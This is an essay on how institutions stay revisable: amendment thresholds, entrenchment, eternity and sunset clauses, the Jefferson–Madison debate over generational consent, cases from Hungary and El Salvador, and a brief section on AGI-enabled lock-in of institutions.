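# Keeping institutions open to revision: amendment rules, sunset clauses and entrenchment, from constitutions to the governance of advanced AI

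## What it takes for an institution to stay revisable

Institutions need a rule for changing their rules, because over time some rules turn out to be mistaken or no longer fit. Much of the evidence on how such rules work comes from constitutions, since nearly every modern constitution contains one and countries have tried many versions. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde, 2017), a guide for drafters from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, warns that when formal change is too hard, necessary reforms fail and the constitution loses both its usefulness and its legitimacy. It also warns that the government of the day can weaken the rights and institutions that constrain it if change is too easy. Treaties, company charters and recent proposals for governing advanced AI raise the same problem.

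### The basic terms

An amendment rule sets out who votes on a change to a constitution or treaty, how many must agree and how long they must wait. In the United States, an amendment usually needs the approval of two thirds of each chamber of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Other countries hold a referendum or make parliament decide twice. In the Netherlands, parliament approves an amendment, a general election follows, and the new parliament must approve it again, this time by two thirds in both houses.

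Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* gives the example of an imaginary ruler, Regina, who may make law on anything except religion. That restriction hardly limits her if she may lift it whenever she likes, but it does if she must first persuade two thirds of her subjects. Entrenchment comes in degrees, from provisional to permanent, as Albert (2017) points out in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, and one constitution can use several degrees at once. South Africa's parliament can amend most of the constitution with two thirds of the National Assembly, but needs three quarters to amend the founding principles.

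A supermajority is a required share above one half, such as two thirds, of either the votes cast or the whole membership. In Böckenförde's example, 60 members of a 100-member body vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The proposal passes if the rule requires two thirds of the votes cast, because it has three quarters of them. It fails if the rule requires two thirds of all members, because it then needs 67 votes and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

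An eternity clause declares some part of a constitution unamendable. Germany's protects human dignity, and more than 70 constitutions contain one. A sunset clause, by contrast, ends a law or agreement on a set date unless someone renews it. For instance, a parliament might give the police emergency powers for two years, after which the powers end without a vote to repeal them.

That leaves the default, meaning what holds if nobody reaches a decision. Two American amendments show how much the default can matter. When Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment in 1972, it gave the states seven years to ratify, and later extended the deadline to 1982. By then 35 states had ratified, three short of the number needed, and both sides considered the proposal dead. Another amendment, on the pay of members of Congress, went to the states in 1789 with no deadline. It stayed pending for two centuries,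 until a student's letter-writing campaign revived it, and it became law in 1992. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert tells both stories in an interview with Leviton.

### Mistakes that stay and safeguards that go

An institution can lose the power to correct itself in two ways. A mistaken rule can stay in place because nobody can get the agreement needed to remove it, or people in power can remove a sound rule and then stop anyone from restoring it.

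The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, suffered from the stuck mistake. It came into force in 1781, and proposals to repair it followed almost at once, including some to remove trade barriers between the states. Every one failed. Amendment required all thirteen states to agree, so each state was a veto player, a body whose agreement is needed for a change. The delegates who met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles eventually gave up on the amendment rule and wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it. Albert told Leviton that they were breaking the rules. The mistake was eventually removed, but only because people stepped outside the law, which is risky for any institution to depend on.

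The new constitution then protected a much worse mistake. For two decades it barred any amendment that would end its protection of the slave trade, however large the majority in favor. An amendment rule can protect a provision in this way whether or not the provision deserves to survive. Germany's constitution uses the same device to protect human dignity.

Hungary after 2010 shows how the loss of a safeguard can begin. The governing majority had won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. According to *Hungary's constitutional transformation*, it did so ten times within half a year, and one of the changes cut back the powers of the Constitutional Court. A new constitution followed in April 2011. Changing that text again takes two thirds of all members, and the Hungarian Parliament's *Voting* adds that cardinal acts, a class of important statutes, need two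 thirds of the members present. A party that once wins two thirds of the seats can therefore put its rules in place and afterwards needs only a little over one third to defend them.

El Salvador reached a similar position in a different way, by loosening its amendment rule. Its constitution used to require two successive legislatures to approve any amendment, with an election between them. On 29 January 2025 the legislature ratified a change that lets three quarters of a single legislature amend the constitution. AP's *El Salvador's Congress clears hurdle to speed constitutional reforms* (2025) reported that President Nayib Bukele's party held 54 of the 60 seats and its allies three more. Amnesty International's *El Salvador constitutional reform without consultation put human rights at risk* (2025) objected that the change left far less time for public engagement. On 31 July the ruling party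 used the new procedure to allow immediate presidential re-election, lengthen the presidential term to six years and abolish the electoral runoff, as El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) recounts.

El Salvador's constitution is now easier to amend on paper, but a later government that wanted to restore the term limit would need the votes of 45 of the 60 legislators, so any 16 could block it. Today's ruling party could lose three quarters of its seats and still come close to blocking the change alone.

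### Easy to change, and still changeable afterwards

These cases require separating two meanings of "flexible." A rule is easy to change if few people need to agree to change it today. An institution stays changeable if, after any change its rules permit, current and future members can still make the next one.

An institution that is easy to change may not stay that way. Suppose a body of 100 members can alter any of its rules by 51 votes, including the voting rule. Those 51 members can lawfully decide that every future change needs 90 votes, and from then on any 11 members can block a change. A mild version of this exists in Israel, which has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution. According to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, the Israeli parliament can pass a Basic Law by simple majority, and some of these laws contain provisions that require a higher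 threshold for changing them. A simple majority can therefore impose a threshold on later parliaments that it did not have to meet itself.

So revisability may itself need protection. If the body of 100 leaves its ordinary rules at 51 votes but requires 80 to alter the voting rule, any 21 members can stop a bare majority from making its decisions harder to reverse. Making the voting rule harder to change thus makes the other rules more likely to remain changeable. Böckenförde lists the amendment provision among those that drafters typically make more rigid than the rest. A protected voting rule is not enough alone. Future votes must also offer a real chance of change, which requires regular elections and an opposition free to win them.

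The 21 members who can stop a power grab can also preserve a voting rule that has turned out badly. A bad voting rule is worse than most mistakes because it obstructs the repair of everything else. Entrenchment also raises a logical problem. Regina's subjects may change her restriction by a two-thirds vote, but it is unclear what vote they need to change the two-thirds requirement itself. Either the requirement governs its own amendment, or the people stand above it and may drop it when they please. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans toward the second view, on the ground that ultimate authority rests with the people and cannot limit itself. The delegates in Philadelphia acted much as if they agreed. On that view, legal entrenchment can bind governments and legislatures, but not a whole population determined to start again.

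### A worked example with one hundred members

If a rule has an expiry date, nobody has to assemble a large majority to get rid of it when it turns out to be a mistake. Whether this helps depends on the vote needed for renewal, which we can illustrate with the body of 100.

Suppose an institution has 100 members, all of whom vote, and repealing a rule takes two thirds of the membership, or 67 votes. If 34 members refuse, at most 66 votes remain and the repeal fails, so 34 members can keep a permanent, mistaken rule in force against the wishes of the other 66. In general, where a decision needs k votes out of n, the smallest group that can block it has n − k + 1 members. Ratifying an amendment to the US Constitution takes 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can stop one.

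Suppose the same rule instead expires after ten years unless 67 members vote to renew it. If the rule is mistaken, its 34 supporters can no longer keep it in place. But if it is sound, such as a guarantee of fair elections, 34 members can end it by withholding their votes, even if the other 66 want to keep it. The expiry date moves the veto from the rule's defenders to its opponents, and 34 members are still enough to use it.

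Renewal by simple majority gives a different result:

| Design | If nobody acts | Members needed to keep a mistaken rule | Members needed to end a sound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, repeal by 67 | The rule continues | 34 | 67 |
| Expires, renewal by 67 | The rule lapses | 67 | 34 |
| Expires, renewal by 51 | The rule lapses | 51 | 50 |
| Permanent, repeal by 51 | The rule continues | 50 | 51 |

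When renewal takes 51 votes, no minority can keep a rule or end it against the majority's will. The last two designs differ only in how they treat a tie. So when every member votes, an expiry date with simple majority renewal works almost the same way as leaving the rule to ordinary majorities. It also gives a sound rule no more protection than an ordinary law has, because 51 members who find a safeguard inconvenient can let it lapse.

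The default also matters when some members don't vote. If 20 of the 100 members are indifferent and abstain, and the threshold remains 67 of the whole membership, 14 committed defenders can keep a permanent rule, because repeal can get at most 66 votes. If the rule instead expires unless 67 members vote to renew it, 14 committed opponents can end it. Control of the agenda has a similar effect. Incumbents who want to remove a permanent safeguard have to propose its repeal and win a public vote, but if the safeguard expires, they may need only to keep its renewal off the agenda.

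A sunset clause can also make a rule hard to restore once it lapses. If a 100-member legislature needs 51 votes to renew a rule but 67 to adopt it again, because the rule counts as part of the constitution, then 50 members can let it lapse and 34 can block its return. A clause meant to keep mistakes from becoming permanent can in this way cause the loss of a safeguard without anyone breaking the law. Drafters therefore have to set at least three thresholds, for adoption, renewal and revival, and the gaps between them can matter more than any one threshold.

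### Arrangements made around AGI

The question of how to keep institutions revisable has reached the governance of advanced AI because arrangements made there might last far longer than any constitution has. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, partly because AI systems could take over work that now depends on people who age, die and change their minds (whether enforcement by AI would really hold a constitution in place is a separate dispute). The paper focuses on what is possible, with little on how likely it is, and assumes that developers learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they intend. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer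 long-run outcomes for some feature of society remain likely. AGI could speed up technical change and shifts of power so much that leaders might rebuild institutions for stability simply to stay safe within their own lifetimes, and a mistake made under that pressure could be very hard to undo. Yet the paper also holds that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever locking in. It suggests that an institution might do well to remain open to a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, and resist all others.

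### Four positions

There are four competing views on how an institution's fundamental rules should be changed. The first is that these rules should expire, so that each generation must adopt them again, as Thomas Jefferson proposed. The second is that they should be hard to change, requiring supermajorities, delays or the consent of several bodies. The third is that ordinary majorities should be able to change any rule, and the fourth is that a small core of rules should be impossible to amend.

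Defenders of expiry think a rule should lapse if nobody acts to renew it, while defenders of entrenchment think it should stay in force unless somebody acts to change it. Majoritarians object to both whenever a minority gets to decide, and ask why 34 people should outweigh 66. Those who favour an eternity clause reply that some majorities use their votes to prevent the next majority from forming, and that no usual threshold is high enough to stop a party that, with its allies, holds 57 of 60 seats. They must then explain who decides which provisions can never be amended, and how a mistaken choice could be corrected. The factual question underlying these disagreements is whether written thresholds and expiry dates govern what politicians do at all, or whether habit and the balance of power settle it first.

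## The case for letting rules expire with each generation

The best-known argument for giving every law an end date comes from Jefferson's letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. Jefferson was then the American minister in Paris and had missed the convention that wrote the US Constitution. *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025) recounts that Jefferson discussed the new text in Paris in 1788 with the Marquis de Lafayette and the pamphleteer Thomas Paine. All three favoured adopting it, though Jefferson and Paine had reservations. The following year, while the French were preparing their own constitution, Jefferson asked Madison, who had done much to shape the American one, whether one generation has the right to bind another.

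### From property to constitutions

Jefferson begins with land, writing that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a thing and take what it produces without owning it, so someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but may not sell the trees. When a landholder dies, his portion returns to society, and his children or creditors may receive it only because society has made a law allowing it. So nobody has a natural right to leave debts on his land that his successors must pay. If he did, he could use up several generations' produce during his own life, and the land would belong to the dead.

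Jefferson then extends the argument from one landholder to a whole people. He reasons that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so if no member can burden the land after death, all of them together cannot either. Heirs routinely pay the debts of the dead, but Jefferson says they do so because a society with authority over both heir and creditor has found the rule convenient. No such authority exists over two generations, so only the law of nature applies between them, and under it one generation is to the next as one independent nation is to another.

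Jefferson illustrates this with a loan. Suppose Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed from Genoa to pay for food and drink, on terms that postponed all interest for 19 years and then charged their successors 12⅝ percent of the original sum every year forever. (That is about 5 percent a year on what the debt would have grown to after compounding at 5 percent for 19 years.) Jefferson thinks the successors owe nothing. The example is persuasive partly because the loan buys nothing that lasts, and Madison would base his reply on loans that pay for lasting benefits.

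Jefferson extends the same reasoning to laws. He argues that the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth's produce, and that government deals only with persons and property. He concludes that a constitution loses its authority when the people who made it are gone, and that anyone who enforces it after that does so by force and without right.

### How 34 years became 19

To work out how long a law may last, Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. A 21-year-old could expect to live another 34 years on average, according to mortality records of the time. This generation could bind itself for 34 years on the day it came of age, for 33 years when its members were 22, and for one year when they were 54.

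Real people are born and die every day, so Jefferson uses mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon to model a society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of everyone alive at a given moment would be dead in 24 years and 8 months. But only adults can agree to a law, and half of the adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years.

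The figure drops from 34 years to 19 because the longer one assumes that everybody is 21 when the law passes, whereas a real electorate contains adults of all ages. If every adult lived to exactly 55, and there were equal numbers at each age from 21 upwards, half of them would be dead after 17 years. Buffon's tables give a slightly longer period because lifetimes vary and many people live past 55.

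This calculation assumes a constant population, in which new adults replace those who die. After 19 years, about 174,000 of the 348,417 adults were already adults when the law passed, and about as many have come of age since. After that point, most of the electorate had no say in the law. A growing population would reach that point sooner. If adulthood began at 18 and everyone died at 80, again with equal numbers at each age, it would take 31 years, and if people lived much longer, the term would be longer still.

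### Why repeal was no substitute

Jefferson denies that the power to repeal laws leaves the living as free as they would be if laws expired. He thinks anyone who defends repeal as an equally good way of exercising the right to be free of old laws has already conceded that right. Repeal would be as good as expiry if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but he says this is true under no form of government. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and checks stand in the way of every proposal. Factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and legislators pursue their own interests. Opponents of a bad law must overcome all of this to repeal it, but if the law has an end date they only have to stop its renewal.

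The earlier example of a 100-member body illustrated this change of default. Jefferson was thinking of entailed estates, perpetual gifts of land to the church, feudal privileges, hereditary offices and monopolies. The few people who gained from these were well placed to block repeal. His practical requests were narrower than his theory. He wanted France to write a 19-year limit on public debt into its constitution, which would make lenders more careful and wars harder to finance, and he asked Madison to have American copyrights and patents last 19 years instead of 14.

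Paine raised the question three years before Jefferson, who believed it was new. Paine was defending Pennsylvania's right to revoke a bank's charter. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution, The Stewardship Doctrine*, he told the state's legislature that a perpetual charter could not exist, that a generation lasted about 30 years on average, and that no public act could stay in force longer. In France, the mathematician and politician Condorcet led the drafting of a constitution for the Girondins, one of the Revolution's parties. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, quotes the 1793 text, which gave the people a permanent right to change their constitution and barred any generation from subjecting later ones to its laws. It never took effect, and France adopted a more conservative constitution in 1795.

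### Madison's objections

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one, but he thought it failed for different reasons in each of three classes of a society's acts: constitutions, laws containing a commitment that the legislature cannot revoke (such as a public debt), and ordinary laws.

For constitutions, he accepted the theory for the sake of argument but raised practical objections. Even the most rational government benefits from the attachment citizens form to it as it ages, and frequent revision would destroy that attachment. Scheduled revision might also create factions that would not otherwise form. Finally, a government that ends on a fixed date unless society acts to renew it risks an interregnum, a period with no lawful government. If a constitution expired on 1 January while the assembly writing its replacement was still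 deadlocked, nobody would have clear authority to collect taxes, try criminals or even call an election for a new assembly.

With debts, Madison thought the theory itself was wrong. He argued that the living have a natural title only to the earth in its unimproved state. Earlier generations improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements are obliged in return to honour the terms attached to them. Some debts also serve people not yet born. A war against an invader protects many generations, and Madison thought the American debt of his day had perhaps been incurred mainly for posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts. He thought fairness required only that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits.

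Madison objected to expiring ordinary laws because most property rights depend on legislation. If that legislation lapsed, the rights would lapse too unless the legislature passed new acts in time, and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight those who wanted a new one. Jefferson had argued that obstacles make it hard to repeal a law, and Madison answered that the same obstacles make it hard to renew one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, steady work would become less attractive, and shrewder people would profit from the uncertainty at others' expense.

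Madison saw no escape from these difficulties except tacit consent, the doctrine that people agree to established laws if they do not object to them. He added that Jefferson needed it too, because majority rule rests on an original unanimous agreement, not on a law of nature, and people who come of age later never expressly accepted that agreement. Without tacit consent, either every newcomer would have to expressly accept majority rule or the whole society would have to adopt every law again unanimously.

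Madison did support end dates for some laws. Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that Madison proposed and won a sunset clause in the First Congress for the Impost Act, which taxed imports. He argued that a revenue law with no end date offended republican principles. Another member, Elbridge Gerry, pointed out that without an end date the president or a single house could block repeal. Madison also said in his letter that he would be glad to see Congress adopt Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens, though he had little hope that it would.

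### Consent when a minority can block repeal

Madison infers consent wherever no dissent appears. This inference gets weaker as a rule gets harder to repeal. When a simple majority can repeal a rule, its survival is some evidence of consent, because a rule that most people disliked would probably not last. But when repeal takes a two-thirds vote, a rule can survive while 66 of 100 members openly oppose it, so its survival is no evidence that most of them accept it.

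This is awkward for Madison, because the constitution he was defending requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. He admits that tacit consent can be dangerous and hopes that wise plans of government will remedy the danger, but he does not say what those plans are. Tremmel proposes that a generation is sovereign if it has a realistic chance of living under constitutional provisions of its own choosing. A constitution that continues by default can pass this test if its amendment rule is manageable, but Tremmel concludes that very rigid constitutions cannot.

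The objection about newcomers is harder for Jefferson to answer. Somebody who turns 21 a year after a law passes would live under it for 18 years without having voted on it, so Jefferson's scheme also binds people who never agreed. Tremmel calls this the "lost generation" objection and has two good replies. Ordinary elections every four or five years also bind people who come of age between votes, though for less time. And a constitution that never comes up for a vote leaves every later generation in the position of the lost one. These replies give reasons to think regular votes are fairer than none, but they do not support the principle that a law can bind only those who consented to it.

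Madison's point about renewal also stands, because if factions and bribery can prevent a repeal, they can also prevent a renewal. A legislature can still replace an import tax after it expires, though the government loses revenue in the meantime. But if a constitution expires, the legislature that would pass the replacement may lose its authority at the same moment. Expiry is therefore much safer for a single statute than for the rules that let a legislature pass statutes.

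### Generations that overlap

Jefferson knew that generations overlap, so he moved from an imaginary cohort to Buffon's mortality tables. He could calculate the length of the term from the tables, but they do not justify his claim that no authority stands above two generations. That claim assumes that one society ends and another begins. Because people die one at a time, the society that made a promise still exists when payment is due, with the same courts and many of the same members. It can hold its younger members to the promise for the same reason that it can make an heir pay a debt.

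The comparison with independent nations hides this continuity. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution, The Stewardship Doctrine* observes that it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because calling two generations separate nations already denies that one may legislate for the other. Gersen thinks Madison's side is clearly right that it is hard to say where one generation ends and the next begins, but he finds Madison's claim that expiry would bring instability much more open to challenge.

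Because generations overlap, the 19-year term is also a choice. After 19 years, the original adults make up less than half of the electorate, but one could equally wait until all of them are dead. Jefferson picks half because he believes that majorities should govern. But then the present majority's wishes should count however old the law is. It is unclear why a majority that wants to change a constitution after five years should wait another fourteen, or why a constitution should lapse after nineteen years if most adults are content with it.

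Generations overlap, so the claim that a law becomes void after 19 years fails. But there is still a good case for giving voters an opportunity to decide on their constitution when most of them have never voted on it and the amendment rule makes it difficult to change.

### Revision at stated periods

Jefferson made a proposal of this kind 27 years later, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval* (1816), after Kercheval asked for his opinion on calling a convention to revise Virginia's constitution. He suggested that the constitution itself should provide for revision every nineteen or twenty years, so that each generation could pass it on "with periodical repairs". Under this plan, the old text stays in force unless the review changes it. Two of Madison's objections therefore do not apply, because a failed convention would leave the country with an outdated constitution instead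 of none, and property rights would not depend on a deadline.

Jefferson and Madison disagreed about whether frequent revision would weaken people's attachment to their constitution, as Madison feared. Jefferson complained that some people treated constitutions as too sacred to touch and credited the people who wrote them with more than human wisdom. He wrote that he had belonged to that generation, and that it had lacked the forty years of experience its successors now had. He compared keeping a society under its ancestors' arrangements to making a man wear the coat that fitted him as a boy. But he did not favour frequent and untried changes, and he thought people had better put up with moderate imperfections because they learn to work around them.

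When Virginia's constitution was forty years old, Jefferson estimated that two thirds of the adults alive at its adoption had died. He asked whether the remaining third had a right to hold everyone else to it. His earlier figure, that half of all adults die within 19 years, implies that even more had died. At least half of the survivors, being older, would die in the next 19 years, leaving at most a quarter alive after 38.

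Jefferson called collecting the people's votes the real difficulty. County meetings covered such large areas that few would attend, and a privately organised vote could misrepresent opinion. He therefore wanted to divide counties into wards small enough for every citizen to attend in person. Each ward would vote yes or no on a question such as whether to revise the constitution, then send the result to the county court, which would pass it upwards. This partly answers his complaint of 1789 that the people cannot assemble themselves. It leaves open who would act if officials ignored the schedule or the count, and in practice scheduled conventions have depended heavily on that. Tremmel recommends a modern version of the plan, in which constitutional reform commissions meet at fixed intervals.

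### Expiry as a way to learn

Most modern arguments for temporary law rest on the fact that lawmakers often have to guess and will know more later, rather than on the rights of the dead. Gersen argues that an end date on an ordinary statute turns one decision into two, and that legislators have seen how the law worked by the time they make the second. This helps more when evidence can settle the question, such as whether a safety rule reduces accidents, than when people simply want different things.

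The case for expiry depends on the later review being more reliable than the original decision. Suppose lawmakers facing an unfamiliar problem choose the right rule 60 percent of the time, and a review ten years later chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. The review reduces the chance of living under a wrong rule from 40 percent to 10 percent. If the lawmakers were right 95 percent of the time, the same review would raise that chance from 5 percent to 10 percent. Gersen agrees that when the original decision is probably correct, expiry adds the work of passing the law again and gives its opponents a convenient chance to end it, and that entrenchment may then be the ideal strategy.

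Gersen also argues that temporary laws help legislators respond to frightening events. After such an event people tend to overestimate the risk of another, and politicians can rarely wait until the alarm subsides. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide later whether to commit to it for the long term. His case study is the American legislation that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. An end date may also make lobbyists more honest. A company that knows more about its industry than legislators do will have to return when the law comes up for renewal, and legislators can then punish it for misleading them. He compares this with venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop if a project disappoints.

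The US Constitution has had a device of this sort from the start, a two-year limit on army appropriations. Alexander Hamilton argued that the limit would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in public, giving the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this argument plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and examine it less closely at renewal, in which case a bad policy could last just as long.

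Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, extend the argument from legislators to the public. They treat a temporary law as a kind of nudge. People may keep an old practice only because they have never tried the alternative, and a temporary rule that makes them try it lets them find out which they prefer.

Other scholars doubt that expiry produces much learning. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and finds that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators could accept that policy, rather than on the temporary policy itself. If so, a law that has worked badly may still be renewed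 because the fallback is worse. Constitutions would be an extreme case, since the fallback may be no constitution at all, which would give legislators reason to renew almost anything.

### Temporary constitutions and postponed decisions

The legal scholar Ozan Varol has applied the idea of expiring rules to whole constitutions. By his definition, as given by Albert (2013) in *New Scholarship Review*, a temporary constitution lapses on its expiry date "unless re-enacted through regular constitutional amendment procedures". Where amendments need a supermajority, renewal needs one too, so a minority can block it and end the entire constitution, including the parts that nobody considers mistaken. The minority could also threaten to do so to win concessions on something else. Renewal by simple majority would remove that threat, but a simple majority could then end every constitutional safeguard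 at once by refusing to renew.

In a later article, which he discussed in an interview with Scholastica, Varol describes what he calls constitutional stickiness. Countries tend to keep much of their previous constitution even during great upheaval, because change is difficult and drafters prefer what they know. An expiry date might therefore bring less disorder than Madison expected, but also less improvement than its supporters want.

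Drafters can avoid putting everything at risk by postponing only the questions they cannot yet answer. In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) study clauses that leave a constitutional matter to the legislature to settle "by law". Of 981 national constitutions, 579 left at least one of the 120 issues they examined to ordinary legislation, and those 579 left an average of 3.88. The practice became more common after the Second World War.

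Ginsburg and Dixon explain it by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and error costs arise when a provision turns out differently from what its drafters expected. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party made such an error in the 1990s, when it was in opposition. It pushed for constraints on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections, but in 2000 it won the presidency and was hampered by the controls it had demanded. Southern delegates to the American convention of 1787 may have made a similar mistake. They let Congress regulate interstate commerce by simple majority in return for twenty years' protection of the slave trade. Some historians think they expected settlement in the southwest to strengthen them before the period ended, but the population grew in the northwest.

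South Africa's 1996 constitution shows how postponement can reduce such errors. Its drafters feared that land reform might damage food supplies and exports, but they did not know which methods would work. They required the state to help citizens gain access to land and left the design of the programme to parliament. Without needing a constitutional amendment, the government later moved from grants that favoured poor individual landholders to a system that gave more help to larger groups and black farming entrepreneurs. Many supporters of land reform disliked the new policy.

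Ginsburg and Dixon argue that postponement often reduces these costs better than sunset clauses do. They also find that each additional "by law" clause is associated with about a 5 percent lower risk of the constitution ending, after controlling for features such as wealth, democracy and ethnic division. It is unclear whether the clauses cause this, because parties that trust one another enough to leave matters open may also be better at keeping a constitution alive. Postponement also has dangers. The legislature may be overloaded or never address the question, leaving a gap in the constitution. If it does address the question, whoever controls it will decide the answer, which matters more for the rules of the next election than for farming grants.

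## The case for making fundamental rules hard to change

Jefferson drafted a constitution for Virginia that let any two of the three branches of government call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it, if two thirds of the members of each of the two agreed. Madison argued against this plan in *The Federalist 49* (1788), one of the newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He agreed that the people are the only legitimate source of power, and that there should be a way to seek their decision on "great and extraordinary occasions". But he thought frequent appeals to them would do harm, especially as a way to settle quarrels between the branches.

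### Madison on who would decide

Madison objected in part that frequent revision weakens people's attachment to their government, an argument he later made to Jefferson. In the essay he explained that every appeal to the people implies a defect in the government, and that people hold an opinion more firmly when they believe many others have long shared it. He wrote that a nation of philosophers might respect the laws for their reasons alone, but that nobody should expect to find one. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (Albert, 2022) cites research suggesting that Madison was right about the effect, since Americans who revere their Constitution are less likely to support amending it. That reverence presumably discourages useful amendments along with harmful ones, which was Jefferson's complaint.

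Madison worried more about public passions. Americans had written their existing constitutions when danger united them, they trusted their leaders, and no party stood to gain from the changes. He didn't expect the same conditions at later conventions.

His greatest objection was that legislators would judge their own conduct. They were numerous, lived among the voters and had friends and relatives throughout the most influential part of society, while few people knew the judges or the executive personally. In a quarrel between the branches, legislators would therefore find it easier to win over the public, and they would also win most of the seats in the convention.

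The same argument applies to any incumbents, including a president whose party controls the legislature. It supports giving the decision to people whose power is not at stake, rather than just raising the threshold. Jefferson's plan already required a two-thirds vote in each of two branches, and Madison still thought it unsafe.

### Ulysses and the mast

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave the case for entrenchment its best-known image in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him even if he begs. This is precommitment, which means binding oneself now to prevent a mistake one foresees making later. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) describes the traditional view that people precommit by making a decision while calm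 to avoid decisions they would make in the grip of passion.

A country might limit its own future choices while it is calm. If its citizens expect that a terrorist attack would tempt them to imprison suspects without trial, they can ban the practice in advance and require two thirds of parliament to lift the ban. The idea is centuries old. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who observed that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods and still gave them no power to repeal established laws.

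The story of Ulysses is a good argument for making people wait before they change a fundamental rule, but a weaker one for letting a minority block the change indefinitely. Ulysses needs the rope for an hour or so and knows exactly what will tempt him, while the drafters of a constitution bind people for generations and have to guess which later decisions will be mistakes. If most citizens still want to change a rule after ten years of argument, their wish is hard to dismiss as a passing passion. We also can't assume that the drafters were calm, since Madison wrote that resentment of the old government had produced a universal enthusiasm for new forms.

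A political community has no obvious equivalent of the rope that held Ulysses to the mast. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson asks in *Parchment and Politics* why powerful people would uphold constitutional rules against their immediate interests. A written amendment threshold restrains a president only if courts, officials, rival politicians or voters act on it.

### Rules that make self-government possible

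In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes asks how a convention that settled matters two centuries ago can be compatible with the consent of people now alive, and why a minority of citizens should be able to block amendments. He answers that some rules create a power instead of limiting one. The rule that bishops move diagonally, for example, helps create chess rather than restricting a game that already existed. Similarly, a population can't decide anything by majority until it has rules on who votes, when they vote and how officials count the result.

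On this view, the living generation, which Jefferson wanted to free from its predecessors' laws, benefits from inheriting fundamental rules. It can argue about taxes or schools without first designing a parliament. Rules that protect newspapers and the opposition also help it, because they let a majority discover its mistakes and give voters someone else to elect.

Holmes's argument explains why people need settled rules for making decisions, but an organization can have settled rules and still change them by simple majority. Justifying a higher threshold also requires showing that people in power are especially tempted to tamper with those rules. This is plausible for election law and press freedom. It is much less plausible for economic policy, yet Hungary's 2011 constitution also requires the basic rules on taxes and pensions to be set by cardinal acts, which need a two-thirds vote. A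 later government without a two-thirds majority therefore can't run its own budget policy in those areas without its opponents' consent, even though fair elections don't require that restriction.

### Binding oneself and binding others

Elster later doubted his comparison of constitutions to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks Seip exaggerated, but he finds the remark more accurate than the idea that people write constitutions mainly to restrain themselves. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears.

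Seip's description fits a party that expects to lose the next election and, while it still can, requires a two-thirds vote to repeal its policies. The party gives up almost nothing, since it would not have repealed those policies anyway, but its successors will find them harder to repeal.

One reply is that people often can't tell whom a rule will bind. Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party demanded controls on the president and was then bound by them when it won the office. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock make this uncertainty central to *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They argue that a person can gain from a partisan rule only if he can predict which issues will come up and how the votes will go, his gains on some issues outweigh his losses on the rest, and everyone else agrees to the rule. These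 conditions are hard to meet when rival groups together write a rule that will last for decades, but much easier when one party can write the constitution alone, because it doesn't need anyone else to agree.

Another reply is that a rule can be worth keeping even if its makers meant it only for other people. A ban on jailing opposition leaders is just as useful to citizens who had no part in adopting it. But anyone who makes this reply is no longer using precommitment to justify entrenchment. They have to defend an entrenched rule by what it protects, and in particular by whether it keeps future majorities able to act or only preserves what today's majority wants.

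### Supermajorities and several bodies

People who want to restrain themselves can make an option harder to take, delay it or remove it. Amendment rules use all three methods, though removing an option raises separate problems.

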